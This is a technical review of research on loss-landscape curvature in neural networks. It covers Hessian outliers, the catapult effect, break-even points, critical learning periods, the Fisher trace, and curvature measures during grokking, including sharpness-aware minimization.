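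The displaced images are artificial, and some have pixel values outside the normal range. In the unmodified data, the correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment with the top eigenvector was −0.11 before the edge and 0.39 at the edge. The trade-off also weakened with more classes. A useful test of any new outlier is therefore to compute how closely its eigenvector aligns with the gradients of different groups of examples, and to check whether the outlier remains when the most aligned group is left out of the measurement.

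These results can be reconciled with those of Song and colleagues, who found the sharpest directions of little use for training. Song and colleagues measured the average loss, which can hide gains in one small group and losses in another. Also, in the theory that Kwag and colleagues use, the benefit comes from the oscillation causing a drift towards lower sharpness, rather than from following the gradient along the sharpest direction.

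### Shared and memorized structure

Memorized examples often have high curvature when measured one at a time, but they may not produce outlier eigenvalues once the curvature is averaged over all the examples. Suppose that each of 1,000 memorized examples has a curvature of 100 along its own direction and none along the others' directions. The average curvature along each of these directions is only 0.1. If every example also has a curvature of 1 along some shared direction, the average there is 1, which is ten times higher.

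*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) tests this idea in OLMo-2 7B. It uses K-FAC, an approximation to the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Gauss-Newton term of the Hessian for cross-entropy loss. In one layer, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly.

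They then removed low-curvature parts of the weights in three layers. The share of memorized training passages that the model reproduced exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Logical reasoning kept 95–106% of its original score, but recall of facts without a source text kept only 74–86% and mathematics 66–74%, so the low-curvature parts hold more than verbatim memories.

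This is some evidence that high average curvature reflects structure that many examples share. However, K-FAC ignores interactions between weight matrices, and an edit based only on the weights' singular values reduced recitation of the training passages equally well. Examples can also share structure without the network generalizing. The network that Gur-Ari and colleagues trained on shuffled labels still had ten outliers, since all its examples used the same ten outputs. A change in the outliers' directions may therefore indicate a transition from memorization to generalization better than their number does.

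### Isolated negative eigenvalues

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, February 2026) presents a theory about the opposite end of the spectrum, for two-layer networks whose target depends on only a few directions in the input. In the main example, each input x is a random vector with d entries and the target is y = (u·x)², where u is an unknown unit vector. Since x and −x have the same target, averaging the inputs weighted by any function of y gives no information about u. Montanari and Wang call such directions hard and prove that, as d grows, gradient descent makes no appreciable progress toward learning them in any fixed number of steps.

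The Hessian can nevertheless contain information about u. For a single neuron, it has the form

H = average of g xxᵀ,

where the weight g depends on the target and on the neuron's current output. The curvature along a unit vector v is then the average of g(v·x)². For most v, the factor (v·x)² is unrelated to g. Along u, it equals the target y. If g tends to be negative when y is large, the curvature along u is unusually low.

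With few training examples, random variation spreads the bulk so widely that it hides this direction. Above a critical ratio of examples to input dimensions, an isolated negative eigenvalue appears below the bulk, and its eigenvector overlaps with u. Gradient descent is unstable along a direction of negative curvature, so even a small initial overlap can grow exponentially. In 5,000 dimensions, a random starting vector typically has an overlap of about 0.014 with u. If that overlap grew 5% per step, it would reach 0.5 in about 73 steps.

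For one neuron with a standard smooth activation function, the theory predicts a critical ratio of about 6. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, the share of runs that found u rose from near zero to near one around this value. The best method known for the problem needs a ratio of only 0.5, so the threshold depends on the network and training procedure as well as the data.

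The same theory offers an explanation for grokking. The network first overfits slightly, then learns u, and the test loss falls. In runs with 5,000 dimensions, this took about 300 steps at a ratio of 10 and about 100 at a ratio of 15. At a ratio of 5, the network never learned u, and at 50 it learned so quickly that there was little delay.

An isolated negative eigenvalue could therefore give advance warning of learning, unlike most of the positive outliers, but only if it persists. The predicted critical ratio is 4.35 at the start of training and 5.85 after ten steps, so at a ratio of 5 the eigenvalue should exist at first and then disappear into the bulk. Montanari and Wang prove when the eigenvalue appears, but they support the claim that it drives the later learning with a heuristic argument and simulations. Their theory also assumes random Gaussian inputs and trains only the first layer.

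Sharpness measures only the largest eigenvalue, so it cannot detect an isolated negative eigenvalue. The eigenvector of the lowest eigenvalue can also differ widely between batches, so an isolated negative eigenvalue is a sign of learning only if the curvature along its eigenvector is also unusually low on fresh examples.

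## Checking the first epochs

The start of training is a convenient first test because curvature changes rapidly then, and researchers can date the early transition without measuring curvature. They can do this by copying a run, slightly changing its parameters or temporarily degrading its training images. Sharpness is hard to interpret in the first epochs, however, because it can fall, spike or rise depending on how the network was set up.

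### Whether sharpness falls, spikes or rises

In *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2023) tracked sharpness in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on small images, and divided training into four regimes. In the first few steps, loss and sharpness can change drastically. Sharpness then stays roughly constant, climbs during progressive sharpening, and reaches the stability limit. The first two regimes are much shorter than the others.

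To compare networks, Kalra and Barkeshli wrote the learning rate as η = c/λ₀, where λ₀ is the sharpness at initialization. On a quadratic loss, training would diverge above c = 2. Their networks trained without diverging at far higher values, and what happened in the first ten steps depended on c, depth and width. The table gives the ranges of c for two convolutional networks trained with squared-error loss.

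| Loss | Sharpness | 5 layers, 512 channels | 10 layers, 128 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Below 2.82 | Below 36.75 |
| Rises, then falls | Falls | 2.82 to 5.65 | 36.75 to 39.39 |
| Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | 5.65 to 17.14 | 39.39 to 48.50 |
| Diverges | | Above 17.14 | Above 48.50 |

At c = 10, loss and sharpness both spiked in the wide, shallow network but fell steadily in the deep, narrow one. The level at which sharpness settled after these steps depended less on the architecture. In seven-layer networks, this level hardly changed with the learning rate up to about c = 2, dropped between 2 and 8, and stayed low above that. With cross-entropy, the results were noisier, and the loss began to spike at about c = 4 in wide networks.

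The size of the network's output at initialization explains much of this. When Kalra and Barkeshli set the initial output to zero, the learning rate at which the loss began to spike no longer depended on depth or width. In *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023) found that some networks skip regimes. Under the μP parameterization, which scales weights and learning rates so that very wide networks still learn features, sharpness rose from the first step at low learning rates. Networks with large initial weights in the standard parameterization never reached the edge of stability, even when their training loss fell below 0.00001. An early fall in sharpness may therefore reflect only the initialization.

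### The catapult

The rise and fall of the loss at high learning rates is called the catapult effect, after *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020). An unstable step raises the loss, but the instability also moves the parameters to a flatter region, where training becomes stable.

A small model shows how. Its output is f = u·v/√w, where u and v are lists of w weights each, and it has one training example with target 0, so the loss is f²/2. Let T be the trace of the Hessian, which is close to the sharpness when the network is wide. One step of gradient descent

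- multiplies f by 1 − ηT + η²f²/w
- adds (ηf²/w)(ηT − 4) to T.

Suppose w = 100, f = 1, T = 2 and η = 1.25. T is above the stability limit of 2/η = 1.6, so training is unstable at first. The output changes sign and grows at each step, and the loss climbs from 0.5 to 5.8 in four steps. Each step also lowers T as long as ηT is below 4, by an amount that grows with f². After five steps, T is 1.4, which is below the limit, and the loss is falling. After eight steps, the loss is 0.014 and T is 1.0.

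With η = 0.5, the same model's output reaches almost zero in one step, and T stays at 1.99. Both runs learn nearly the same function, but one ends with twice the curvature of the other. A large, lasting change in curvature can therefore occur without any difference in what the network has learned.

In a very wide network of width w, f must grow to about √w before T changes noticeably. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023), this takes a number of steps proportional to log w, because f grows exponentially. The early spike is therefore brief even in large networks.

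A spike in the loss alone is poor evidence that training has moved to a different valley, because a catapult, despite its name, often leaves the parameters in the same one. Kalra and Barkeshli measured the loss along the straight line between the parameters at initialization and after the catapult. In the five-layer network, the loss already spiked at c = 2.82, but a barrier appeared only from c = 5.65, where sharpness also began to spike. In the ten-layer network, they found no barrier.

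### The break-even point

The catapult needs a learning rate that is too high for the initial curvature. In their study of the break-even point, Jastrzębski and colleagues considered runs that start out stable and become sharper. Their model follows the parameters along the sharpest direction only, and treats the loss there as quadratic. It assumes that sharpness rises while training along this direction is stable and falls once it is not. With batches of S examples from a training set of N, training is stable if

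(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²(N − S)/(S(N − 1)) ≤ 1,

where λ is the sharpness and s² is the variance of the curvature across examples. The break-even point is the first step at which the left side reaches 1.

Training reaches this point earlier with smaller batches because mini-batch noise lowers the stability limit. Suppose s is five times λ and the training set is large. With η = 0.01, the break-even sharpness is 160 for batches of 100, 188 for batches of 400 and 200 for the full batch. At η = 0.1, all three values are ten times lower, so a run that sharpens along the same path reaches its break-even point sooner.

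The model also assumes that gradient noise is strongest along the sharpest direction and grows in proportion to sharpness. Jastrzębski and colleagues drew two conjectures from it about real networks:

- A higher learning rate or a smaller batch lowers the maximum that sharpness reaches during training, and also the maximum of the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance.
- It makes the eigenvalues of both matrices more even, because the stability limit holds down the largest eigenvalue more than the others, and it lowers the maximum total variance of the gradients.

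In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked at 26.27 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211.17 with 0.01. Multiplying each peak by its learning rate gives 2.6 and 2.1, close to the full-batch value of 2. Jastrzębski and colleagues estimated the Hessian on about 5% of the training images, which tends to overstate sharpness and may explain part of the excess. The largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance peaked at 0.68 with the higher rate and 3.30 with the lower.

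The total gradient variance peaked at 5.56 in a run trained with batches of 10 and at 10.86 in one trained with batches of 100. The researchers measured both runs with batches of 128, so the lower peak doesn't contradict the fact that small batches give noisier gradients. Training with small batches had led to a region where the examples' gradients differ less. The learning rate's effects on gradient covariance also appeared in larger networks, including the language model BERT during fine-tuning. Jastrzębski and colleagues did not test the second conjecture on the Hessian.

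Both peaks came early, at a training accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on film reviews. In the convolutional network, individual steps began to raise the training loss around the same time.

This account fits later work on the edge of stability, in which Damian and colleagues explained the fall in sharpness that the break-even model assumes. The break-even point is essentially the arrival at the edge of stability, adjusted for mini-batch noise. When it occurs depends on the learning rate and batch size. The experiments did not test whether the network computes anything different afterwards. Sharpness also does not always peak early. Kalra and Barkeshli often saw it only fall at the start, and attributed the discrepancy to differences in initialization and in how the two studies scaled the learning rate.

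### Blurred images and the Fisher trace

A better test requires an early transition whose timing is known independently. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, based one on a finding from biology. Kittens that cannot see through one eye during a certain period after birth never develop normal vision in it, however long it is open later. To imitate a cataract, Achille and colleagues blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They trained a convolutional network on the blurred images for some number of epochs, then on sharp ones for 160 more.

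If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. Blurring the images for just 40 epochs, starting at different times, located the sensitive period more closely. The damage was greatest when the blur started at around epoch 30, and there was little or none when it started late.

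This is not a general inability to adapt, since networks recovered fully from a period of training on upside-down images or permuted labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, presumably because a network trained on noise doesn't learn to rely on coarse features. Critical periods also appeared with a constant learning rate and with Adam, so a falling learning rate cannot be the whole explanation. They were more severe in deeper networks.

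Achille and colleagues compared this sensitivity with the trace of the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher trace is the average squared length of the per-example gradient when the labels are drawn from the network's own predictions, so computing it requires no true labels. In training without blur, the trace rose steeply, peaked at the same time as the sensitivity, and fell as test accuracy levelled off. When the images were blurred, the trace rose higher and stayed high after the blur was removed. The norm and spread of the ordinary gradients showed no clear trend.

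This directly compares a curvature measure with an independently dated change, but the match is loose. A 40-epoch blur starting at epoch 30 lasts until epoch 70, so the sensitivity curve cannot date the change precisely. The researchers also fitted sensitivity to the Fisher trace using an exponential with three free constants, which makes a close fit easier to get.

The rise and fall of the trace could also have a simpler cause. For two classes, the Fisher trace is the average of p(1 − p)‖∇f‖², where p is the predicted probability of one class and ∇f is the output gradient. If ‖∇f‖² grows from 10 to 100 while p goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the trace rises from 2.5 to 9. If p then goes to 0.99 while ‖∇f‖² stays at 100, the trace falls to about 1. Any classifier whose outputs become more sensitive and then more confident will show this peak, whether or not it has a critical period.

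Differences between layers are harder to explain this way. Without blur, the middle layers had the largest share of the Fisher trace. After 100 epochs of blur, the upper layers had the largest share, and they kept it when the sharp images returned. If the blur ended earlier, the trace partly shifted back to the middle layers. Upside-down images, which do no lasting harm, left the distribution unchanged.

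### Lowering the Fisher trace directly

If high early curvature harms the final network, lowering it should help. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues tested this in image classifiers in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2020). Across runs with different learning rates or batch sizes, a lower Fisher trace in the first 2 to 7 epochs correlated with higher final test accuracy. They then trained networks at a learning rate 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one, which normally produces a high early trace and strong overfitting, and added a penalty to keep the trace low. The table gives test accuracy.

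| Network and data | Best learning rate | Low learning rate | Low learning rate with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.9% | 36.9% | 49.9% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.9% | 71.3% | 79.7% |
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.7% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

Starting the penalty many epochs into training made final accuracy clearly worse, and the gap to the best learning rate remained. A short delay seemed to help slightly.

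Jastrzębski and colleagues also trained two networks for 20 epochs, one with strong and one with weak regularization, and then continued training eight copies of each with the same weak regularization. The copies that started from a low Fisher trace tended to end in flatter regions, so the effect of the early regularization on curvature persisted after all copies were regularized equally.

The penalty experiments are interventions, so they are stronger evidence than the matching peaks in the blur experiments. But besides changing curvature, the penalty slows learning, especially on mislabelled images. With a quarter of the CIFAR-100 labels replaced at random, it raised the test accuracy of VGG-11 from 41.7% to 60.2%. Penalizing gradients computed with completely random labels worked about as well as penalizing the Fisher trace. Penalties on the ordinary gradient or on the gradient with respect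 to the image also reduced the early trace, but usually recovered less of the lost accuracy. A low trace alone therefore doesn't guarantee the benefit, and slower memorization may account for much of it. The experiments also didn't include blurred images, so they don't show that the Fisher trace causes critical periods.

### Critical periods in linear networks

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found critical periods in networks that multiply their input by several matrices in a row, with nothing nonlinear in between. One of their networks adds the outputs of two parallel pathways, which are like two eyes. When they stopped one pathway from learning for the first 150 epochs, the other pathway learned every feature and the blocked one never caught up. A block of the same length in the middle of training affected only features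 that the network had not yet learned, and one late in training had almost no effect.

The cause is a race between the pathways. Let A and B be their contributions to a feature whose correct total is 10. If all layers in a pathway have the same scale, A grows in proportion to

A^(2 − 2/D) × (10 − A − B),

where D is the number of layers, and B grows likewise. Suppose that both start at 0.1 and that B is blocked until A reaches 1. With one layer, the pathways then grow at equal speed and end at about 5.5 and 4.5. With two layers, growth is proportional to size, so they keep their ratio of ten to one and end at 9.1 and 0.9. With four, the larger contribution grows disproportionately fast, and they end at 9.8 and 0.2. Once the total is 10, neither grows any more, so a late block changes nothing.

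Here the network ends up computing the same function whichever pathway dominates. Kleinman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which early training could harm generalization. They trained linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 matrix after first training them on a more complex one. Long initial training raised the final error of networks with two or three layers, but not of those with one. The harm disappeared when the training data included at least 3,000 of the 10,000 entries.

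This challenges the idea that curvature causes critical periods, because depth and competition for features are enough to produce one. It doesn't rule curvature out, because Kleinman and colleagues did not measure the Hessian, and the curvature of a deep linear network does change during training. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) reports catapults to flatter minima in such networks. The pathway experiment is also a special case, which *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes from the general loss of a network's ability to learn because it depends on a deliberate defect in one half of the network. The safest reading is that a Fisher peak can accompany a critical period without producing it.

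### Small perturbations

In a May 2025 study, Zhou and colleagues dated the early transition by sensitivity to small perturbations instead of lost accuracy. Like Kwok and colleagues, they trained two copies of a network on identical batches, adding a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ to one copy at a chosen step. They later measured the test loss along the straight line between the copies' weights, and how often the two copies classified a test image differently.

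In VGG-16, perturbations before about step 2,500 led to solutions separated by a substantial loss barrier, but later perturbations did not. The barrier became visible only after step 2,500, even when the perturbation came much earlier. The direction of the parameter vector changed at about the same step. The learning rate stayed at 0.1 until epoch 80, so no scheduled change can explain the timing.

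Zhou and colleagues also tracked the neural tangent kernel, a table of the inner products between the output gradients of every pair of examples. The kernel changed quickly at first and much more slowly later. In ResNet-20, it slowed between steps 100 and 500, the same interval in which the network stopped being sensitive to perturbations. The kernel is closely related to the Gauss-Newton term of the Hessian, but their distance measure ignores the kernel's overall size. The result therefore suggests that the pattern of curvature settles at the transition, but not whether sharpness peaks there. The study covers only image classification.

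### Which dates agree

The table gives times in epochs for networks trained on CIFAR images. Times that a study reports in steps are converted assuming 128 images per batch, or 391 steps per epoch.

| Measure | Network | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| First change in sharpness (Kalra and Barkeshli) | 5- and 10-layer convolutional networks | First 10 steps |
| Separation after a perturbation (Zhou and colleagues) | ResNet-20 | Epochs 0.3 to 1.3 |
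| Separation after a perturbation (Zhou and colleagues) | VGG-16 | Epoch 6 |
| Separation under different data orders (Frankle and colleagues) | VGG-16 | Epoch 3 |
| Separation under different data orders (Frankle and colleagues) | ResNet-20 | Epoch 5 |
| High early Fisher trace (the penalty study) | ResNet-26 | Epochs 2 to 7 |
| Greatest harm from blur (Achille and colleagues) | All-convolutional network | Blur starting at epoch 30 |

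The Fisher trace and the separation tests give times of the same order of magnitude, but in different networks and with different learning rates. Blur does the most harm much later, long after networks in the separation tests have become stable. The low-error region a network will end up in can evidently be fixed while the image features it uses can still change, so these are probably two separate transitions.

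Sharpness is the least useful of these measures because its first change comes too early and its later peak depends on the learning rate and batch size. Changes in the kernel match the perturbation test in timing, and changes in the Fisher trace match sensitivity to blur, but each match comes from a single study. A common cause could also explain them. For example, the critical period lasted longer when Achille and colleagues trained at a low constant learning rate, and a low learning rate also delays sharpening. More weight decay made the critical period longer and less abrupt. If it also broadened the Fisher peak in the same way at a fixed learning rate, that would be better evidence of a connection than matching timing in one set-up.

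## Checking curvature during grokking

Grokking is a cleaner test of curvature measures than the early phase of training because it is easy to tell when held-out accuracy jumps. On small arithmetic tasks, some curvature measures change before the jump and others during it. Researchers disagree on whether generalization requires low curvature, but experiments so far provide stronger evidence that weight decay causes it.

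### Slingshots and early oscillations

The first studies linked grokking to instability in the optimizer. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak and Littwin (2022) kept training networks with Adam long after the networks had fitted their training data. Training alternated between stable and unstable periods, with sudden spikes in the loss, and the norm of the last layer's weights followed the same cycle. Without weight decay or other explicit regularization, the networks generalized almost exclusively at the onset of these "slingshots".

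If instability triggers generalization, early signs of instability might predict grokking. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first epochs. It found a similarity between these oscillations and validation accuracy, but noted that a large learning rate increases oscillation without directly producing grokking. The learning rate also affects how long grokking takes, so oscillation and timing could be correlated across runs even if neither influences the other.

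Later work traced the slingshots to rounding errors. Cross-entropy pushes the correct output up in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its predicted probability, and pushes the wrong outputs down by the same total. With two classes and 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the correct output exceeds the wrong one by about 17. The correct output then gets no upward push, although the wrong one is still pushed down. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this softmax collapse. It tentatively suggests that the zero gradients shrink Adam's running averages until one update becomes very large, and that the resulting spike helps generalization by moving the network out of the collapse.

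*Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reported that the loss spikes disappear in 64-bit arithmetic. According to *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), they also disappear with a version of cross-entropy that preserves the tiny gradients, and in runs with weight decay they only slow grokking. Nanda and colleagues had already found that networks can grok without slingshots. Thilak and Littwin did observe spikes coinciding with generalization, but this probably depended on the number format. Repeating a run in 64-bit arithmetic is therefore a good check whenever a loss spike coincides with generalization.

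### The commutator defect

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, looked for an early warning of grokking in the curvature. The networks were two-layer transformers with about 290,000 parameters, each trained with AdamW on half of the table for an operation modulo 97. With weight decay, they grokked addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b², but never a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab.

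Xu measured the commutator defect, which describes how much the order of two gradient steps matters. From the same parameters, one takes a step on mini-batch A and then one on mini-batch B, and compares the result with B followed by A. If the slope of the loss is the same everywhere, both orders end at the same point. If θ_AB and θ_BA are the two end points, g_A and g_B the gradients at the start and η the step size, then

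defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖).

Xu defined the onset of growth as the first step at which the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. In all 12 runs of the four operations that grokked, the onset came 600 to 1,600 steps before held-out accuracy reached 90%, with an average lead of 1,117 steps.

Runs that never generalized would have triggered the same warning. In the two operations that did not grok, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold. It eventually grew more than 500-fold in the runs that grokked, but the early parts of the curves overlap, so the difference is clear only in hindsight. Xu also saw comparable growth when training the four easier operations without weight decay, and those runs did not generalize.

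The lead also depends heavily on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.001, the defect began to grow at about step 1,600, and accuracy jumped at about step 2,700 on average. At 0.00003, the onset came at about step 8,000 and the jump at about step 136,000. Xu describes this as a longer warning, covering 95% of the run. But the jump came 50 times later and the onset only five times later, so the onset is little help in predicting when the jump will come. It may mark the end of memorization. At rates of 0.003 and above, the onset and the jump roughly coincided.

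Xu also did not track when the circuits formed. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the circuit began forming long before accuracy jumped, so the defect may not appear before the circuit starts to form.

### How shrinking gradients raise the defect

A Taylor expansion shows what the defect measures. After a small step on A, the gradient on B is approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A, where H_B is the Hessian of the loss on B. The two steps therefore end at

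θ_AB ≈ θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A.

Exchanging A and B gives θ_BA. The difference between them is η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), so

defect ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖).

Each term in the numerator contains one gradient, and the denominator contains two. If both gradients become 50 times shorter and the Hessians stay the same, the numerator falls 50-fold and the denominator 2,500-fold, so the defect rises 50-fold without any change in curvature.

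Gradients shrink after memorization, but under cross-entropy, which Xu used, curvature usually shrinks too. With two classes, an example's gradient is proportional to 1 − p and its main curvature term to p(1 − p). When p is close to 1, the two shrink at nearly the same rate, so growing confidence alone has little effect on the defect. A batch's gradient can also shrink because its examples' gradients increasingly oppose one another, which lowers gradient coherence. The Gauss-Newton terms of the Hessian have no negative eigenvalues, so they cannot cancel like this, and the defect rises.

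Xu describes no control for gradient length. Plotting the numerator and the two gradient norms separately would provide one. Without that control, the 30- to 50-fold growth in runs that never generalize may mostly reflect shorter gradients. The growth of more than 500-fold in grokking runs is harder to explain this way, but shorter gradients could still account for it.

### Intervening on the defect

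Xu tried to raise the defect by kicking the parameters along the commutator direction, θ_AB − θ_BA, every 50 steps after memorization. The kicks were 50 to 500 times as long as an ordinary gradient step. All 27 runs generalized at around step 3,200, no earlier than usual, and kicks in random directions made no difference either. This is fairly direct evidence that such kicks do not trigger grokking.

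In another experiment, Xu found the 16 directions that best described how the attention weights had changed in an earlier run, then weakened the part of each gradient outside them. Removing three quarters of that part delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs. With 16 random directions instead, partial removal caused almost no delay, but full removal also prevented grokking.

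Xu's experiment restricts the updates, not the curvature, so it shows only that the network must move in more than 16 directions to grok. It does not establish Xu's conclusion that grokking requires curvature to grow outside the main path. The random control is also weaker than it looks, because 16 random directions out of 290,000 contain almost none of the gradient. Weakening everything else therefore shrinks nearly the whole gradient by one factor, and Adam largely undoes such rescaling.

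Xu proposes a mechanism involving the singular values of the attention matrices. In one addition run, the two largest became nearly equal at step 1,700, the defect rose at step 2,000, one became dominant at step 2,800, and the network grokked at step 3,100. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), a companion study, plots the gap between the two largest singular values against a commutator measure. Grokking runs moved across the plot, while runs without weight decay stayed near their starting point. The plot separates the groups more clearly than the defect does, but weight decay acts directly on the matrices, so the gap could partly reflect weight decay.

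### The case that flatness is necessary

A separate line of research asks whether a network must reach a flat region before it can generalize. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, argue that it must. They use relative flatness, which combines the curvature of the last layer with the size of its weights. For cross-entropy, a common formula is

relative flatness = ‖W‖² × average of (1 − ‖p‖²)‖φ‖²,

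where W is the last layer's weight matrix, p is the vector of predicted probabilities for an example and φ is the input to the last layer. Despite the name, a low value means a flat solution.

In a two-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, relative flatness stayed high during memorization and fell sharply only when generalization began, so it gave no advance warning. Neural collapse, in which each class's examples cluster around a single point in the last hidden layer, began earlier, during memorization.

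Han and colleagues intervened on both neural collapse and relative flatness. Preventing neural collapse in an image classifier left its accuracy unchanged. Rewarding sharp solutions held validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 60%, compared with about 78% in normal training. When they removed this reward at epoch 200 and applied standard regularization, accuracy recovered and relative flatness fell from 2,210 to 1.9. They found similar delays in generalization in a vision transformer and two small language models.

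This case is stronger because disturbing the last layer did not always harm generalization, whereas pushing it towards sharpness did. The results also fit the theory behind the measure, in which flatness helps only if the network's features represent new data as well as training data. Han and colleagues do not claim that flatness is sufficient, and they report that encouraging it brings little improvement.

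However, relative flatness also depends on confidence. With two classes, 1 − ‖p‖² equals 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.99, doubling the last layer's weights raises p to about 0.9999 and makes relative flatness 24 times lower without changing any classification. Rewarding high relative flatness therefore also rewards large weights and uncertain predictions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their reward conflicts with cross-entropy for this reason, so this conflict, rather than sharpness itself, may explain the lower accuracy.

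### Sharpness-aware minimization

In October 2026, Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested the opposite intervention with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, the optimizer

1. computes the gradient,
2. moves the parameters a distance ρ uphill along it,
3. computes the gradient again at the new point,
4. returns to the original parameters and updates them with the second gradient.

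Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) approximately minimizes the highest loss within distance ρ of the current weights. Moving 0.1 from a minimum along a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss by 0.5, compared with 0.005 if the curvature is 1. SAM therefore favours the flatter minimum.

Harwani trained transformers with one or two layers on addition modulo 97 and 113, using 30% of the pairs for training. None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalized, whatever the value of ρ. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalized. The table gives averages for a one-layer network on addition modulo 113, with ρ = 0.75 for SAM.

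| Training | Runs that generalized | Final held-out accuracy | Final sharpness | Final relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.0021 | 48 |
| SAM | 0 of 5 | 45% | 0.00025 | 2.7 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| SAM and weight decay | 5 of 5 | 100% | 1.23 | 1,600 |

SAM alone gave the flattest networks by both measures, but they still did not generalize. Flatness is therefore not sufficient for generalization, though Han and colleagues had not claimed it was. The last row is a more serious challenge to them, because these networks generalized with a relative flatness value more than 30 times that of the unregularized ones. So generalization does not require a value below some fixed level.

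Harwani measured curvature only at the final checkpoint, so Han and colleagues could reply that relative flatness may still have fallen within each run as the network generalized. Some of the final values may also be misleading. The two-layer networks trained modulo 113 with weight decay alone ended with an average sharpness of 59,100 and an average accuracy of 88%, even though all five had earlier passed 99%. Some were probably in the middle of an instability when training ended.

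The lack of weight decay can also explain why the memorizing networks have low sharpness. Their weights can keep growing, which makes the predictions more confident and so lowers the curvature. This can happen whether a network has learned the rule or only the examples, so low final sharpness is poor evidence of either.

SAM sped up generalization when Harwani combined it with weight decay. In the one-layer network on addition modulo 97, the best value of ρ cut the average time to generalization fourfold, from 11,169 epochs to 2,798. In two-layer networks, the best speed-ups were 2.0 and 1.6 times. SAM computes two gradients per step, so in terms of compute the one-layer gain is about twofold and the two-layer gains disappear. Harwani also found faster generalization in image classifiers and text models.

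Harwani attributes the speed-up to flatness, but the table doesn't support this for the one-layer network, where SAM with weight decay gave a higher final sharpness than weight decay alone. SAM may have lowered curvature earlier in the run, but confirming this would require measuring curvature during training.

### Equal trace, different solutions

Harwani also proves that memorizing and generalizing networks can have the same Hessian trace. The inputs are vectors of d entries, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two. In the memorizing network, each hidden neuron responds to exactly one training example. The simplest generalizing network has only four neurons, one for each combination of signs in the first two entries. Both networks fit the training data perfectly, with exactly one neuron active on each example.

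With squared-error loss and no remaining error, the trace is the average squared length of the output's gradient. Only the active neuron contributes, and in both networks this gives

trace = r² + (d + 1)/r²,

where r sets the scale of the weights. With d = 10 and r = 1, both traces are 12. With 100 training examples, however, the squared weights add up to 9,200 in the memorizing network and 16 in the generalizing one. Weight decay therefore favours the generalizing network, and the trace favours neither.

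Two networks with the same Hessian trace can differ in sharpness, meaning the largest eigenvalue. In the memorizing network, the curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions, each with an eigenvalue of 0.12. In the generalizing network, many examples share each neuron, and the largest eigenvalue is about 1 if the examples are evenly distributed. That makes it about eight times sharper than the memorizing network, which matches the earlier finding that structure shared between examples produces high average curvature.

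The theorem also offers a partial explanation of the speed-up. In a simplified model of SAM, an eigenvalue λ acts like a larger one, λ(1 + γλ), where γ grows with ρ. Harwani shows that some memorizing networks are stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM, so SAM can help training move away from them. In the example above, though, the generalizing network would be unstable under SAM too, because its sharpest direction is even sharper. The stability argument therefore doesn't explain why training settles on the generalizing solution, which Harwani attributes to weight decay.

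### The sharpness dimension

Because neither the trace nor the largest eigenvalue reliably separates the two kinds of solution, a measure that uses the whole spectrum might do better. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, April 2026) proposed one such measure, the sharpness dimension. One step of gradient descent multiplies the length of a small displacement along an eigenvector by |1 − ηλ|. The logarithm of this factor is positive if nearby parameter settings move apart in that direction and negative if they move together. To calculate the sharpness dimension, one sorts the logarithms from highest to lowest and adds them until the next one would make the total negative. The dimension is the number of logarithms added, plus a fraction for the next one.

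For example, suppose a network has three parameters, η = 0.01 and eigenvalues of 250, 20 and 50. The factors are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5, and their logarithms are 0.41, −0.22 and −0.69. The first two logarithms add up to 0.18, and adding the third makes the total negative. The sharpness dimension is therefore 2 + 0.18/0.69, or about 2.3.

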